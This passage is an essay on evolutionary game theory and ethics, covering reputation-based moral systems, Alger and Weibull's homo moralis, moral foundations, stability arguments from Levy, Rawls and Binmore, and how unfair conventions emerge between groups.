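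In a petulant population, someone in bad standing regains a good name by refusing, so a person who always refuses can do better than one who cooperates. Suppose Tanya and Cinque's payoff when both confess rises from 1 to 2. A person who always refuses then gets 5 by exploiting a good partner and loses her good name. Next time, she and her partner refuse each other, so she gets 2 and regains her good name. She averages 3.5, more than the 3 that cooperators get. Peña and colleagues compare the petulant system to honour cultures, where people restore their standing by retaliating rather than apologising. The petulant system also produces less cooperation than the contrite one. If observers are wrong one time in ten and every attempt to help succeeds, petulant people help 81 per cent of the time and contrite people 91 per cent.

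### The theorem on stability in every dilemma

The main theorem concerns the 114,688 "righteous" systems, in which the strategy responds to reputation and, as errors vanish, nearly everyone helps and is in good standing. When attempts to help never fail and observers' mistakes become vanishingly rare, a righteous system is stable in every dilemma of all three classes if and only if it combines the contrite discriminator with a consistent assessment rule.

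The proof rules out every system that some newcomer can invade in at least one dilemma. Only 12,800 systems resist people who never help. Of these, 4,608 also resist people who always help, and 256 of those also resist rival discriminating strategies. All 256 are contrite and consistent, and Peña and colleagues then check that they resist every other strategy.

Only one of the leading eight is among the 256. All eight are stable in every prisoner's dilemma, but they do very differently elsewhere. The first three columns of verdicts concern how someone treats a partner in bad standing:

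| System | Good person helps | Bad person helps | Bad person refuses | Snowdrift games | Stag hunts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (Standing) | good | good | bad | 1 | 0 |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | bad | good | bad | 1 | 1 |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | good | good | good | 0 | 0 |
| L4 | good | bad | good | 2/3 | 0 |
| L5 | bad | good | good | 0 | 1 |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | bad | bad | good | 2/3 | 1 |
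| L7 | good | bad | bad | 0 | 0 |
| L8 | bad | bad | bad | 0 | 1 |

L1 and L2 use the contrite discriminator, and the others use the plain one. Only L2 and L6 are consistent. In snowdrift games, a system scores 0 if, when two people in bad standing meet, each gets the same verdict whether they help or refuse. Digging alone then does not harm a person's reputation and gives a higher payoff than staying stuck, so contrite newcomers always spread.

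A reputation system is stable in stag hunts only if a person with a good reputation loses it by helping someone with a bad one. Suppose a hunter with a good reputation meets one with a bad reputation who is trying to make amends. She gets 4 if she helps him and 3 if she refuses. Under the Standing rule, she keeps her good reputation either way, so she does best by helping everyone. Under the Consistent Standing rule, her next partner won't help her if she helps him, so she gets 4 from this hunt and 0 from the next. If she refuses, she gets 3 and then 4.

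Standing's stability index of 0 in stag hunts may not count against it. A low index means that another strategy can spread, which may or may not reduce cooperation. If everyone came to help unconditionally, people would stop shunning wrongdoers but would keep cooperating, because joining a willing partner to hunt stag yields 4, while hunting a hare alone yields 3.

The theorem also assumes that people use the same moral system in every dilemma. As Peña and colleagues point out, a society could use L3 in prisoner's dilemmas, L1 in snowdrift games and L5 in stag hunts. It would be just as stable, though none of the three is consistent. But everyone would have to recognise which game they were in and switch systems together.

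### Shared and private reputations

The results depend on everyone agreeing about who is in good standing. In the model, one observer judges each encounter and the whole population adopts that judgment, perhaps through gossip or a central authority.

Suppose instead that Ann and Ben form their own opinions by Stern Judging, and both see Dora refuse to help Carl. If Ann thinks well of Carl and Ben doesn't, Ann condemns Dora and Ben approves of her. They agree about Dora only if they agree about Carl, so each disagreement leads to another. If each of them makes occasional independent mistakes, they eventually agree only half the time, no more than by chance. Dora's reputation then no longer depends on whom she helps, so she has nothing to gain by helping.

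Scoring doesn't have this problem, because Ann and Ben only need to see whether Dora helped. Standing has it only when she refuses, since helping anyone counts as good. Consistent Standing has it whenever Dora is in good standing, because whether her act is right then depends on what the observer thinks of Carl. The rules that the theorem favours therefore depend heavily on the assumption that reputations are shared.

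Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, say it is still unclear whether cooperation is stable under private judgement. They developed a method for tracking who thinks well of whom, and tested each of the leading eight norms against people who always help and people who never do. They find that certain verdicts within the norms determine how much people cooperate and whether cooperation is stable. Peña and colleagues leave private judgement to future work. Real communities probably fall between fully public and fully private judgement, since people gossip but don't believe everything they hear.

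### What the model holds fixed

Strategies compete in these models, but assessment rules don't. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) describes the leading eight as stable against newcomers who act differently, but doesn't test them against newcomers who judge differently. Judging also has no effect on an observer's payoff.

Peña and colleagues show that, once a population judges by a consistent rule, conduct that matches the rule can resist newcomers who act differently. They conclude that "selection favors this alignment of judgment and conduct", but this result doesn't explain why people would come to judge that way. Explaining that requires a model in which ways of judging also spread or die out.

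Experiments show that people help those with good reputations more, and give more when others may hear about it. Researchers still disagree about which assessment rule people use. Peña and colleagues predict that this rule will match how people act, and experiments could test this prediction.

The model's reputations are also coarse. Someone who refuses to help move a sofa gets the same bad reputation as someone who leaves a stranger to drown, and one act of help can restore either one's good reputation. *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations* (2021) allows three levels of reputation, which is still far fewer than people distinguish.

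### Consistency and integrity

Peña and colleagues liken consistency, which requires us to judge others by the standard we keep ourselves, to moral integrity and the absence of hypocrisy. They also call it closely related to the golden rule, that we should treat others as we would have them treat us. Consistency does seem to be part of integrity, since a man who cheats on his taxes and condemns others for doing the same lacks integrity.

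But consistency is a relation between a population's common strategy and its common assessment rule, not between one person's conduct and her own convictions. Suppose Dora believes that everyone deserves help. She helps Carl and thinks well of others who do the same. Her conduct matches her convictions, yet under Consistent Standing she loses her good reputation because her neighbours' strategy was to refuse him.

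Hypocrites fail in the model only because an observer watches every encounter. The model therefore can't be used to distinguish a person who keeps her word for its own sake from one who keeps it for her reputation. Many people would say that integrity depends on how someone acts when unobserved.

Consistency also doesn't limit what the standard can be. In a perfectly consistent system, people in good standing could refuse to help anyone and regard one another as good for refusing. "Good" and "bad" are also arbitrary labels here, as Peña and colleagues note. If we swap them throughout a system, people behave exactly as before, so only 524,800 of the million systems really differ. In the model, being good means having the label that makes others treat you in a certain way. Whether someone with that label deserves the treatment depends on whether the standard is good.

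## Utility functions that evolution would select

Selection acts on strategies in the evolutionary and reputation models so far, but on what people want in models of preference evolution. Each person has a utility function and chooses the option with the highest utility, but the function spreads or dies out according to the payoffs received by the people who have it, such as their number of offspring.

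Promise-keepers like Tanya die out if people meet at random, but other kinds of conscience might survive, depending on what people know about one another. If others can see that you hate being cheated, they may treat you better, by enough to make up for any disadvantage of the hatred. Several economists found earlier that evolution selects for selfishness if nobody can see anyone else's preferences and people meet at random. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) keeps preferences private but assumes that people meet their own type more often than they would by chance, and evolution then usually selects against selfishness.

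### Homo moralis

Let π(x, y) be the payoff to someone who uses strategy x against someone who uses y. Alger and Weibull call a person homo moralis if her utility function is

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x),

where κ is a number from 0 to 1 that they call her degree of morality. The first term contains her actual payoff. The second contains the payoff she would get if the other person did the same as she does. If κ is 0 she is selfish, and if κ is 1 she considers only what would happen if everybody acted likewise.

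Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are numbers of offspring. If Cinque cooperates, Tanya's utility is 3 if she cooperates and 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ if she defects, so she cooperates if κ is at least 1/2. If he defects, her utility is 3κ if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so she cooperates if κ is at least 1/3.

She needs less morality to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator because she gains less by defecting. She gains 1 by protecting herself against a defector and 2 by exploiting a cooperator. The moral term favours cooperation by the same amount in both cases, because two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If κ is 0.4, she cooperates with people who defect and defects on people who cooperate, which is the opposite of how most people treat those who keep or break their word. In dilemmas where defecting gains her more against a defector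 than against a cooperator, the order of the two thresholds is reversed.

These thresholds assume that Tanya has to choose one act or the other. Alger and Weibull also let people randomise. In that case, two people with the same κ both defect if κ is at most 1/4 and both cooperate if it is at least 2/3. For values in between, each cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), which is 2/3 when κ is 1/2. Full cooperation requires a higher κ when people can randomise, because an occasional defection does little harm even if everyone copies it. Two people who defect occasionally seldom do so at the same time, and when only one defects, they still average 2.5 each.

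### Why selection would favour it

Suppose a few newcomers use strategy x in a population that uses y. With probability r, the degree of assortment, a newcomer meets another newcomer and gets π(x, x). Otherwise she meets a resident and gets π(x, y). Her average payoff is

(1 − r) π(x, y) + r π(x, x),

which is the utility function of homo moralis with κ equal to r. Residents who have this utility function are already doing what would be best for a newcomer, so no newcomer can do better than they do.

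Full siblings have an r of 1/2, as in Hamilton's rule. If the residents have a κ of 1/2, they cooperate two thirds of the time and get an average payoff of about 2.56. A newcomer who always cooperates averages 2.5, and one who always defects averages 2.33. But in a selfish population, the residents get 1 and a newcomer who always cooperates averages 1.5.

The theorem shows that homo moralis with κ = r is evolutionarily stable against every type that would act differently as a newcomer, provided that its best reply to its own behaviour is unique. It also shows that if every strategy has some possible type committed to it, selection works against any type that settles on a single strategy that homo moralis with κ = r wouldn't settle on.

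The model assumes that the population is very large, that people meet in pairs, and that the interaction is the same for both people. Most importantly, it assumes that nobody observes their partner's preferences. People play an equilibrium as if they knew how common each type was and how likely they were to meet it, but not which type they had met.

Assortment can have cultural as well as genetic sources. If two siblings each independently copy a parent with probability 0.8 and a random adult otherwise, both copy a parent 64 per cent of the time, and r is 0.32. If graduates learn their business values at school and a fifth of them go into partnership with a schoolmate, r is 0.2. The model takes the degree of assortment as given. Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025) report in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* that Jonathan Newton has shown that the result doesn't hold when the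 degree of assortment itself evolves.

Another problem is that the theorem selects behaviour, and different utility functions can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an altruist adds half of the other person's payoff to her own. With the same payoffs as before, two such altruists each cooperate with probability 2/3, as do two people with a κ of 1/2. The functions still differ, because the altruist always defects against a partner who always cooperates, while homo moralis defects half the time. But two altruists paired together do as well as two homo moralis paired together. Avataneo and colleagues report a stronger criticism by Aslihan Akdeniz, Christopher Graser and Matthijs van Veelen, who find that altruism matches or outperforms Kantian morality if equilibria can involve randomising.

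### How close is this to Kant?

Alger and Weibull present the second term as an application of Kant's instruction to act only on a maxim that you could will to be a universal law. Kant considers a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the man can't consistently will that everyone act as he does. The second term instead favors the strategy that would bring homo moralis the highest payoff if everyone used it. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, calls the link between Kant and equilibria of this kind "quite loose", and mentions another interpretation, rule utilitarianism, which judges acts by rules whose general adoption would have the best results.

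Kant also doesn't let people trade duty for advantage, whereas anyone with a κ below 1 will do so if the advantage is large enough. Alger and Weibull's later essay *Morality* (2016) extends the theory to groups. In a large group, the stable type acts as if a randomly chosen share of the others would copy her, which they call a "random law". Since the share depends on assortment, their theory predicts that the same person will be more moral within her extended family than in a large anonymous market, while a Kantian would say that she owes strangers the same honesty.

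Even someone with a κ of 1 can leave the people around her worse off than a selfish person would. Alger and Weibull give an example suggested by Ariel Rubinstein, adapted here to a conversation. If one person talks and the other listens, the talker gets 2 and the listener 1. If both talk they get 0.5 each, and if both listen they get nothing. In a country where everyone always talks, a selfish visitor listens, because 1 is more than 0.5, and her host gets 2. A visitor with a κ of 1 talks 60 per cent of the time, because that would be the best rate if everyone adopted it. She averages 0.7 and her host 1.1, so both do worse than if she were selfish.

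Jon Elster objects that this kind of reasoning is magical thinking, because it treats your choice as if it could make other people choose the same. This seems mistaken as a description of homo moralis, who has accurate beliefs about how others will act and whose moral term expresses what she cares about. But the objection raises the question of why she should care about a hypothetical world in which everyone copies her. Assortment explains why such a concern would spread, since newcomers do tend to meet people who act as they do, though it doesn't give her a reason to have the concern.

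### Five moral foundations

Homo moralis has only one moral dimension, so people can differ only in how moral they are. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues think that moral judgements rest on at least five foundations, which they call care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Avataneo and colleagues ask whether evolution could favour all five. They represent each foundation as a rule for adding bonuses to the payoffs of any game in which two people each choose between two acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the rules work as follows:

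| Foundation | What earns a bonus | In the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Whatever leaves the other person better off | Cooperating with anyone |
| Fairness | Whatever makes the payoffs most equal | Doing what the other person does |
| Loyalty | Helping people who do what would be best if both did it, and harming those who don't | Doing what the other person does |
| Authority | Whatever puts you furthest ahead of the other person | Defecting against anyone |
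| Sanctity | Doing what would be best if both did it | Cooperating with anyone |

People act on their payoffs plus the bonuses, but selection depends on the payoffs alone. Unlike Alger and Weibull, Avataneo and colleagues assume random meetings and let people see each other's preferences. They show that any two of the foundations lead to different behaviour in at least one game, and that the five together can produce almost all the preferences that are stable in almost any game. Fairness and sanctity are enough to do this, as are care and loyalty. More than one foundation can also be stable in the same game, so people with different moral outlooks can coexist in the model.

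In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every foundation except authority can be stable, but only if the bonus for cooperating with a cooperator is exactly 2. If it is smaller, people would rather exploit a cooperator for 5 than cooperate for 3. If it is larger, they will also cooperate with someone who cooperates 99 per cent of the time, who can then take advantage of them. Tanya's reluctance to confess, which took 3 off her payoff, is therefore too strong to be stable. A bonus of exactly 2 would leave her indifferent between cooperating with a cooperator and exploiting him, but people with firm moral convictions don't usually describe themselves as indifferent.

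Avataneo and colleagues use the term "moral overdrive" for preferences that remain stable however much we multiply the bonuses, so that morality can override payoffs. Each of the five foundations allows this in some game, but no principle that allows it in a game improves on the best result that selfish people could reach there in a symmetric equilibrium. Moral overdrive can still help people who would otherwise stay in a worse equilibrium. In the example of the two cafés, an overwhelming attachment to the better one would be stable and would help friends who had settled on the worse one. This isn't an improvement in the theorem's sense, because selfish friends could also have settled on the better café.

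The results depend on people being able to read each other's characters, and there is some evidence that they can. In an experiment by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, strangers who talked for as little as ten minutes became substantially better at predicting who would defect. But if each person occasionally fails to see the other's preferences, and these failures are independent, no preference is stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

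It is also unclear how closely the rules match the foundations they are named after. Haidt's authority foundation includes deference to superiors, but the authority rule only rewards being ahead. Avataneo and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that their games are too simple to contain a hierarchy.

To test the theory, they compare countries. In a market with many traders, your choice hardly affects anyone else, so care has little influence on what you choose, while there is no limit on how strong sanctity can be. They therefore predict more sanctity and less care in market-oriented countries. They measure sanctity with a survey index of how far people rank ideals such as free speech above material concerns such as low prices, and care with a question about whether it is important to help people living nearby. The World Values Survey data fit both predictions. But the index may not measure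 what most people mean by sanctity, and differences in wealth might explain the same pattern. The correlations also don't show that evolution or learning produced the differences.

### Caring about doing the right thing

Laboratory experiments provide more direct evidence about what people want. In the dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous recipient. Alger and Weibull cite a review by Christoph Engel, which found that people give 28 per cent of the money on average, although 36 per cent give nothing.

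Homo moralis can explain such gifts. Suppose chance gives one person £11 and another £1, and each person's utility is the logarithm of their wealth, so an extra pound matters more to a poorer person. If the richer person has a κ of 1/2, she will give the other £3. The moral term in her utility function is highest for the gift she would favour if she were equally likely to make it or receive it, much as in Harsanyi's argument. Economists have also proposed utility functions in which people dislike inequality or care about the total amount everyone receives.

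*Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) reviews experiments that no utility function based only on the resulting amounts of money can explain. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. As with the slices of cake, whether people accept a division depends on the alternatives. They are more likely to accept 8 for the proposer and 2 for themselves if the proposer's only other option was to keep all 10 than if the only other option was an even split.

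In other experiments, some people tell the truth even when a lie would give them and the other person the same amount of extra money. Kant would also have told the truth, but Homo moralis would lie whatever her κ, because the lie raises both her own payoff and the payoff she would get if everyone did the same.

*From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) describes a dictator game run by John List. Dictators with $10 could give up to $5 to a recipient with $5, and about 70 per cent gave something. When List also let them take a dollar from the recipient, the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20 per cent took the dollar. Some people who gave would have kept the money if they could also have taken a dollar, even though giving would have had the same effects.

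Capraro and Perc conclude that people care about following their personal norms, meaning their own standards of right and wrong. They propose the utility function

uᵢ(a) = vᵢ(πᵢ(a)) + μᵢPᵢ(a).

Here vᵢ is the value that person i places on the money πᵢ(a) she gets from action a. Pᵢ(a) is how right she thinks the action is, and μᵢ is how much she cares about doing what she thinks is right.

Suppose a dictator has $10 and can keep it all or split it evenly with a recipient. She rates the even split 9 out of 10 for rightness and keeping everything 2, and each point is worth a dollar to her. The split scores 5 + 9 = 14 and keeping everything scores 10 + 2 = 12, so she splits the money. If she could also take money from the recipient, keeping what she has might seem less bad. If she now rates it 5, it scores 15, and she keeps the money. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber found a shift of this kind,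 but they asked people what others would think appropriate, which leaves open whether people follow their own standards or other people's. In a study by Arthur Schram and Gary Charness, advice from others about what was appropriate made dictators more generous only when their choices were public, which suggests that people follow their own standards in private.

### Preferences over descriptions

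If judgements of rightness affect what people do, the way an act is described can also affect whether they do it. People are more likely to turn down a low offer in the ultimatum game if the instructions call this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than if they call it "reducing the proposer's payoff", which people rate as morally worse. In another game, one person chooses between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. More people choose the equal division if the instructions call it "more fair", and more choose the unequal one if the instructions call it "more generous".

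More people cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma called "the community game" than in one called "the Wall Street game", perhaps because the name leads them to expect their partner to cooperate. But such expectations can't explain the choice between equality and a larger total, since only one person decides.

Capraro and colleagues argue that economists need utility functions defined on descriptions of acts as well as on their outcomes. Two descriptions of the same act can then have different utilities. As with redescribing options, this makes it too easy to fit any behaviour unless something limits which differences in wording count. They suggest that sentiment analysis, which measures how positive or negative a text is, could help explain where these utilities come from. If researchers could use it to predict people's choices from the instructions alone, the theory could be tested and shown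 to be wrong, which is an advantage over a theory that assigns utilities after the choices are known.

The evidence doesn't support all framing effects equally. Several researchers have failed to replicate a finding that people in dictator games are more generous when they can take money from the recipient than when they can give it. And even when a label changes people's judgement, that doesn't show that it changes what is right. Unlike whether you lied, the name of the button you pressed isn't a morally important fact about your act.

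### Does the moral term explain anything?

The moral term can't explain a choice if we infer it from that same choice. For example, if we think someone's moral term is large only because she split the money, we can't use the term to explain why she split it. Capraro and Perc avoid this circularity by asking people how right they think each action is, then using the ratings to predict behaviour.

They also cite a study by Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov, who measured how willing people were to follow rules in a task that involved nobody else. Their willingness predicted how much they gave in the dictator game and which offers they refused in the ultimatum game. In another experiment, asking people what they thought was morally right raised their donations to charity by 44 per cent, though the question may also have hinted at what the researchers hoped to see. Still, these results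 together suggest that a concern for doing right affects behaviour in many settings, which a single choice could not show.

The ratings don't explain why people think an even split is right. Homo moralis has an advantage here, because it derives the moral term from the payoffs rather than from people's judgements. But because it uses only payoffs, it can't explain why people refuse to tell a lie that benefits everyone, or why the name of an act matters. Capraro and Perc suggest that personal norms might come from internalising behaviour that pays in the long run, and they leave it to future research to identify that behaviour.

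An evolutionary account may fit the behaviour without identifying the motive. Alger and Weibull say that their theory does not address the immediate causes of moral behaviour, which might include culture, genes and hormones. Suppose Tanya cooperates with her brother two thirds of the time. She might care about his welfare half as much as her own, or she might give equal weight to her own payoff and to what would happen if everyone did as she does. In a population of people like her, she would have the same number of offspring with either motive.

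## Social stability as a test of moral norms

Tanya's cooperation with her brother could last whichever motive was behind it. Someone choosing norms for a whole society may think it matters only that the norms last. A norm that people soon abandon does little good, however admirable it is, so perhaps we should prefer norms that would survive. To judge this idea, we need to know what survival involves, because theorists use "stable" to mean several different things.

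### What "stable" can mean

In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing strategy alone. A small group that changes together can still displace some equilibria, such as one in which everyone claims the whole of a shared cake. An evolutionarily stable strategy is an equilibrium that also resists such groups.

Stability also depends on what a population does after a small disturbance. Skyrms calls an equilibrium locally stable if a population near it stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the population also returns to it. The even mix of rock, paper and scissors is only locally stable, because the population circles around it. Even asymptotic stability doesn't guarantee that a population will reach the equilibrium, since it may start too far away.

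In 1990 Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed a stability test for populations whose members never stop making mistakes, so that no state lasts forever. Roughly, a state is stochastically stable if the population spends a good part of its time there even as mistakes become extremely rare. If only one state is stochastically stable, the population spends nearly all its time there when mistakes are extremely rare.

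These tests can disagree about the stag hunt. With the earlier payoffs, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare; otherwise the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. Everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both evolutionarily and asymptotically stable. Suppose that thirty people each do whatever would have paid best against the previous day's mix, but each has a 1% chance of making a mistake each day. Hunting stag pays best only if more than two thirds of them hunted stag the day before, so 11 mistakes on the same day can end stag hunting, but it takes 21 to end hare hunting. Eleven mistakes on the same day are more than 10²⁰ times as likely as 21. In the long run these people will spend almost all their time hunting hare, though they would all get twice as much if everyone hunted stag.

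All these tests change the mix of behaviour and keep everything else fixed. Arnon Levy's *Evolutionary Models and the Normative Significance of Stability* also considers structural changes, such as who meets whom and how people learn. For example, a norm that withstands cheats in a village may still collapse when the villagers move to a city.

### Stability for the right reasons

None of these notions involves people's motives. John Rawls wanted a just society to have "stability for the right reasons", which means that citizens keep to its basic institutions because they find them just, not because they fear punishment or lack the power to change them. In *Political Liberalism* he asked whether such stability was possible. He called a peace that rests only on a balance of power a modus vivendi.

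Suppose that each of two religious communities gets a utility of 3 from living in peace. Attacking the other lowers a community's utility by 4, and winning raises it by 10. If each has an even chance of winning, attacking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, so both keep the peace. If one community grows until its chance of winning is 0.8, its expected utility from attacking rises to 4 and the peace ends. But if its members think that suppressing a religion is wrong, and this lowers their utility from attacking by more than 1, the peace survives.

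Rawls's kind of stability can make an arrangement robust to changes in power, which is a practical advantage as well as a moral one. Levy is unsure whether anyone can model it, and he works with the weaker notion of lasting behaviour, which is compatible with any motive. Rawls's notion also can't serve as an independent test of whether an arrangement is just, because we must already have decided that it is just before we can say that people support it for the right reasons. We can find out whether a behaviour would last without first deciding whether it is just.

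### Two arguments from stability

Levy sets out two ways to argue from an evolutionary model to a conclusion about which norms to accept. One treats stability as a good to weigh against others:

1. A society that adopted this norm would soon drift away from it.
2. Such upheavals distress people, make it hard to plan, and force people to insure themselves against change.
3. These harms count against adopting the norm.
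4. So we have some reason not to adopt it, which other reasons may outweigh.

The other treats stability as a constraint, using the principle that we ought to do only what we can do:

1. A society ought to pursue an ideal only if it can realise it.
2. Realising an ideal means keeping it going, not just reaching it for a moment.
3. People in a society organised in a certain way would soon abandon this ideal.
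4. The society in question would be organised in that way.
5. So it ought not to pursue this ideal.

The arguments are much older than evolutionary models, which supply only the claims about what people would abandon. Kant rejected world government because he thought its laws would lose their force as it grew, until it lapsed into anarchy. Hobbes, on Levy's reading, combined the two arguments. He thought that only strict authoritarian rule would last, and that the disorder that follows any other regime is worse than living under authoritarian rule. Levy adds that some interpreters think Hobbes's state of nature is itself stable, which would make it an example of something both stable and terrible.

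The constraint is easy to apply too strictly. An arrangement that collapses after forty years may still have been worth having, and people can sometimes sustain an unstable one with effort. We also have to ask which society's motives the model assumes. A common criticism of socialism is that people work hard only if they are paid more, and that such incentives would undermine equality. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that this criticism assumes the motives that capitalism encourages. In his view, the main difficulty is that nobody yet knows which institutions could make socialism work with other motives.

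Levy concludes from Cohen's reply that when we use a model to explain the past, its assumptions only have to match how people lived. When we use it to judge an ideal, its assumptions describe the society we would be aiming for, so we can object to them on moral grounds. In the grid models of cake division, for example, people copy their most successful neighbour, but we might hope that the citizens of a better society would think for themselves. Levy reports that when Alexander let people predict their partner's claim and choose the best reply, the population could move away from equal shares. Someone who values both independent thinking and equal division therefore can't assume that a society with one will keep the other.

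If many models with different networks and ways of learning give the same result, we don't need to decide which of them describes the ideal society. Levy calls checking for such agreement "robustness analysis" and stresses that it can undermine a result as well as support it.

Both arguments can only count against a norm. Levy regards the constraint as a filter that removes some candidates, and he thinks the case for any that remain has to draw on other values. He also notes that too much stability can be harmful, since it keeps a society from adapting.

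### Binmore's social contract

The economist Ken Binmore gives stability a larger role. He defines a social contract as the common understandings that let people coordinate their behaviour. Widerquist (2009), in *Review of Ken Binmore, Natural Justice*, writes that, for Binmore, a good contract must be stable, efficient and fair, in that order. We first identify the contracts that would hold, then discard those under which someone could get more without anyone getting less, and then choose a fair one from the rest.

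Stability comes first because no outside power makes people keep a social contract. *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) argues that only an equilibrium is self-policing. Cooperation can be an equilibrium when people expect to meet again, as with Tit for Tat. Suppose Tanya and Cinque play their Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each threatens to defect forever if the other ever defects, which is harsher than Tit for Tat. If δ is the chance of another round, Tanya's expected total is 3/(1 − δ) if she always cooperates. If she defects at once, she gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is one half or more.

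The same threat can sustain much less equal contracts. Suppose they alternate between rounds in which both cooperate and rounds in which Tanya defects while Cinque cooperates. She averages 4 and he averages 1.5. If he rebels, he will end up with 1 a round, so if he is patient enough, he does best to keep to the contract. The contract is also efficient, since no other pattern would give him more without giving her less. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. Roughly, sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs that give each of them more than the others could limit them to.

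Binmore says in his lecture that there are usually many efficient equilibria, although Levy describes him as claiming that only an egalitarian contract is both stable and efficient. Binmore thinks fairness evolved as a way of choosing one of the efficient equilibria without a leader. He models fairness as Rawls's original position, in which people bargain as if they didn't know which person they would turn out to be.

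Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, reproduces an example from Binmore's book in which Adam and Eve have to agree on one of ten places to meet. If they don't meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. These are the three places that matter, with what each person gains by meeting there:

| Place | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 48 | 576 |
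| 7 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 600 |
| 8 | 36 | 16 | 52 | 576 |

Place 6 is the egalitarian solution, because the gains are equal. Place 8 is the utilitarian solution, because it has the highest sum. Place 7 has the highest product, which makes it the Nash bargaining solution, a prediction of what two rational people would agree on if they relied only on their bargaining power.

Suppose the numbers are comparable between Adam and Eve. If they don't know who they will be, each can expect an average gain of 26 from place 8 and only 24 from place 6. So if someone will hold them to their agreement, they should choose place 8. But if nobody will, Eve can refuse to accept 16 once she learns that she is Eve, and demand to bargain again as if she might be Adam. At place 6, neither of them has anything to gain from bargaining again. *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore, 2006) concludes that outside enforcement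 leads to utilitarian norms and its absence to egalitarian ones. Since our ancestors had little outside enforcement when they acquired a sense of fairness, Binmore expects that sense to be egalitarian.

His egalitarianism is unusual, however, because before comparing people's gains, he divides each gain by a number for how worthy their culture considers that person. He also argues that these numbers change over time until the egalitarian solution coincides with the Nash bargaining solution. In the example, Adam's worth would settle at 3 and Eve's at 2, since 30/3 = 20/2, and people would come to regard place 7 as fair. If Adam's payoff from not meeting then rose from 4 to 22, the Nash bargaining solution would move to place 8, and ideas of fairness would eventually follow. Ślepowroński objects that such an outcome may have very little to do with equality. This would not trouble Binmore, who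 thinks fairness norms help to balance power and don't replace it. But then we can't infer much from people calling a contract fair about whether it treats the weaker party well.

Other models don't all favour the same bargain either. Justin Bruner studied a problem from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in which two neighbouring musicians each want to play while the other is silent. When Bruner let a population of each kind of musician evolve under the replicator dynamics, the Nash bargaining solution was the most likely result. In another of his models, people first negotiate over which outcomes to consider and then bargain over those. There he tested for evolutionary stability, and the utilitarian solution did best. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they differ both in what people bargain about and in the test of stability. But for Adam and Eve, the two solutions are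 different places. Anyone who wants to learn from evolution which place is fair needs a reason to prefer one model other than the stability of its result.

Ślepowroński also doubts that Binmore's theory supports the reforms he hopes for. Binmore would like societies to use the original position for large questions as well as everyday ones like who washes the dishes. Yet he offers no proof that it would be stable on that scale, and he warns against drawing conclusions about whole societies from small groups. He also says little about other ways of coordinating, such as markets and hierarchies, though a successful argument would have to show that fairness does better than these.

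### A stable, efficient and unfair convention

Stability and efficiency together still allow serious unfairness. Suppose a society consists of Blues and Greens, who can tell each other apart, and that a Blue and a Green often play the cake game with three possible claims. The Blue's share comes first in each cell:

| | Green claims 1/3 | Green claims 1/2 | Green claims 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue claims 1/3** | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |
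| **Blue claims 1/2** | 1/2, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| **Blue claims 2/3** | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the custom is that Blues claim two thirds and Greens one third. A Blue who claims half or a third gets less, and a Green who claims half or two thirds gets nothing. So anyone who changes their claim alone is worse off, and under the replicator dynamics the population returns to the custom after any small disturbance.

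When greedy and modest people can't recognise each other, they waste a third of the cake on average. Blues and Greens waste nothing, because everyone can see who is supposed to claim what. The custom is therefore as efficient as equal division, but it gives one group twice as much as the other because of its colour.

Such a custom can arise without any difference in talent or power. In 2001 Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young simulated people who claimed 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a pie, remembered what recent partners had claimed, and usually chose the claim that would have done best against those earlier claims. Each person also had a coloured tag that did not affect what anyone could do. People kept separate memories for partners of each colour, and sometimes one colour ended up regularly taking 70 per cent of the pie when dealing with the other.

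This can start by chance. If four of the last five Greens that a Blue met claimed 30 per cent and the fifth claimed 50, claiming 70 would have earned her an average of 56, more than the 50 from claiming half. Once Greens mostly remember Blues who claimed 70, their own best claim is 30, which confirms what Blues expect.

Cailin O'Connor's 2019 book *The Origins of Unfairness* finds, across many models of this kind, that unfair conventions between groups emerge easily. Being in a minority can be enough to put people at a disadvantage. If Greens are a tenth of the population and people meet at random, nine tenths of a Green's partners are Blues, but only a tenth of a Blue's partners are Greens. Greens therefore adapt to Blues faster than Blues adapt to them. Greens often settle early on the safe claim of a third, which makes it profitable for Blues to claim two thirds.

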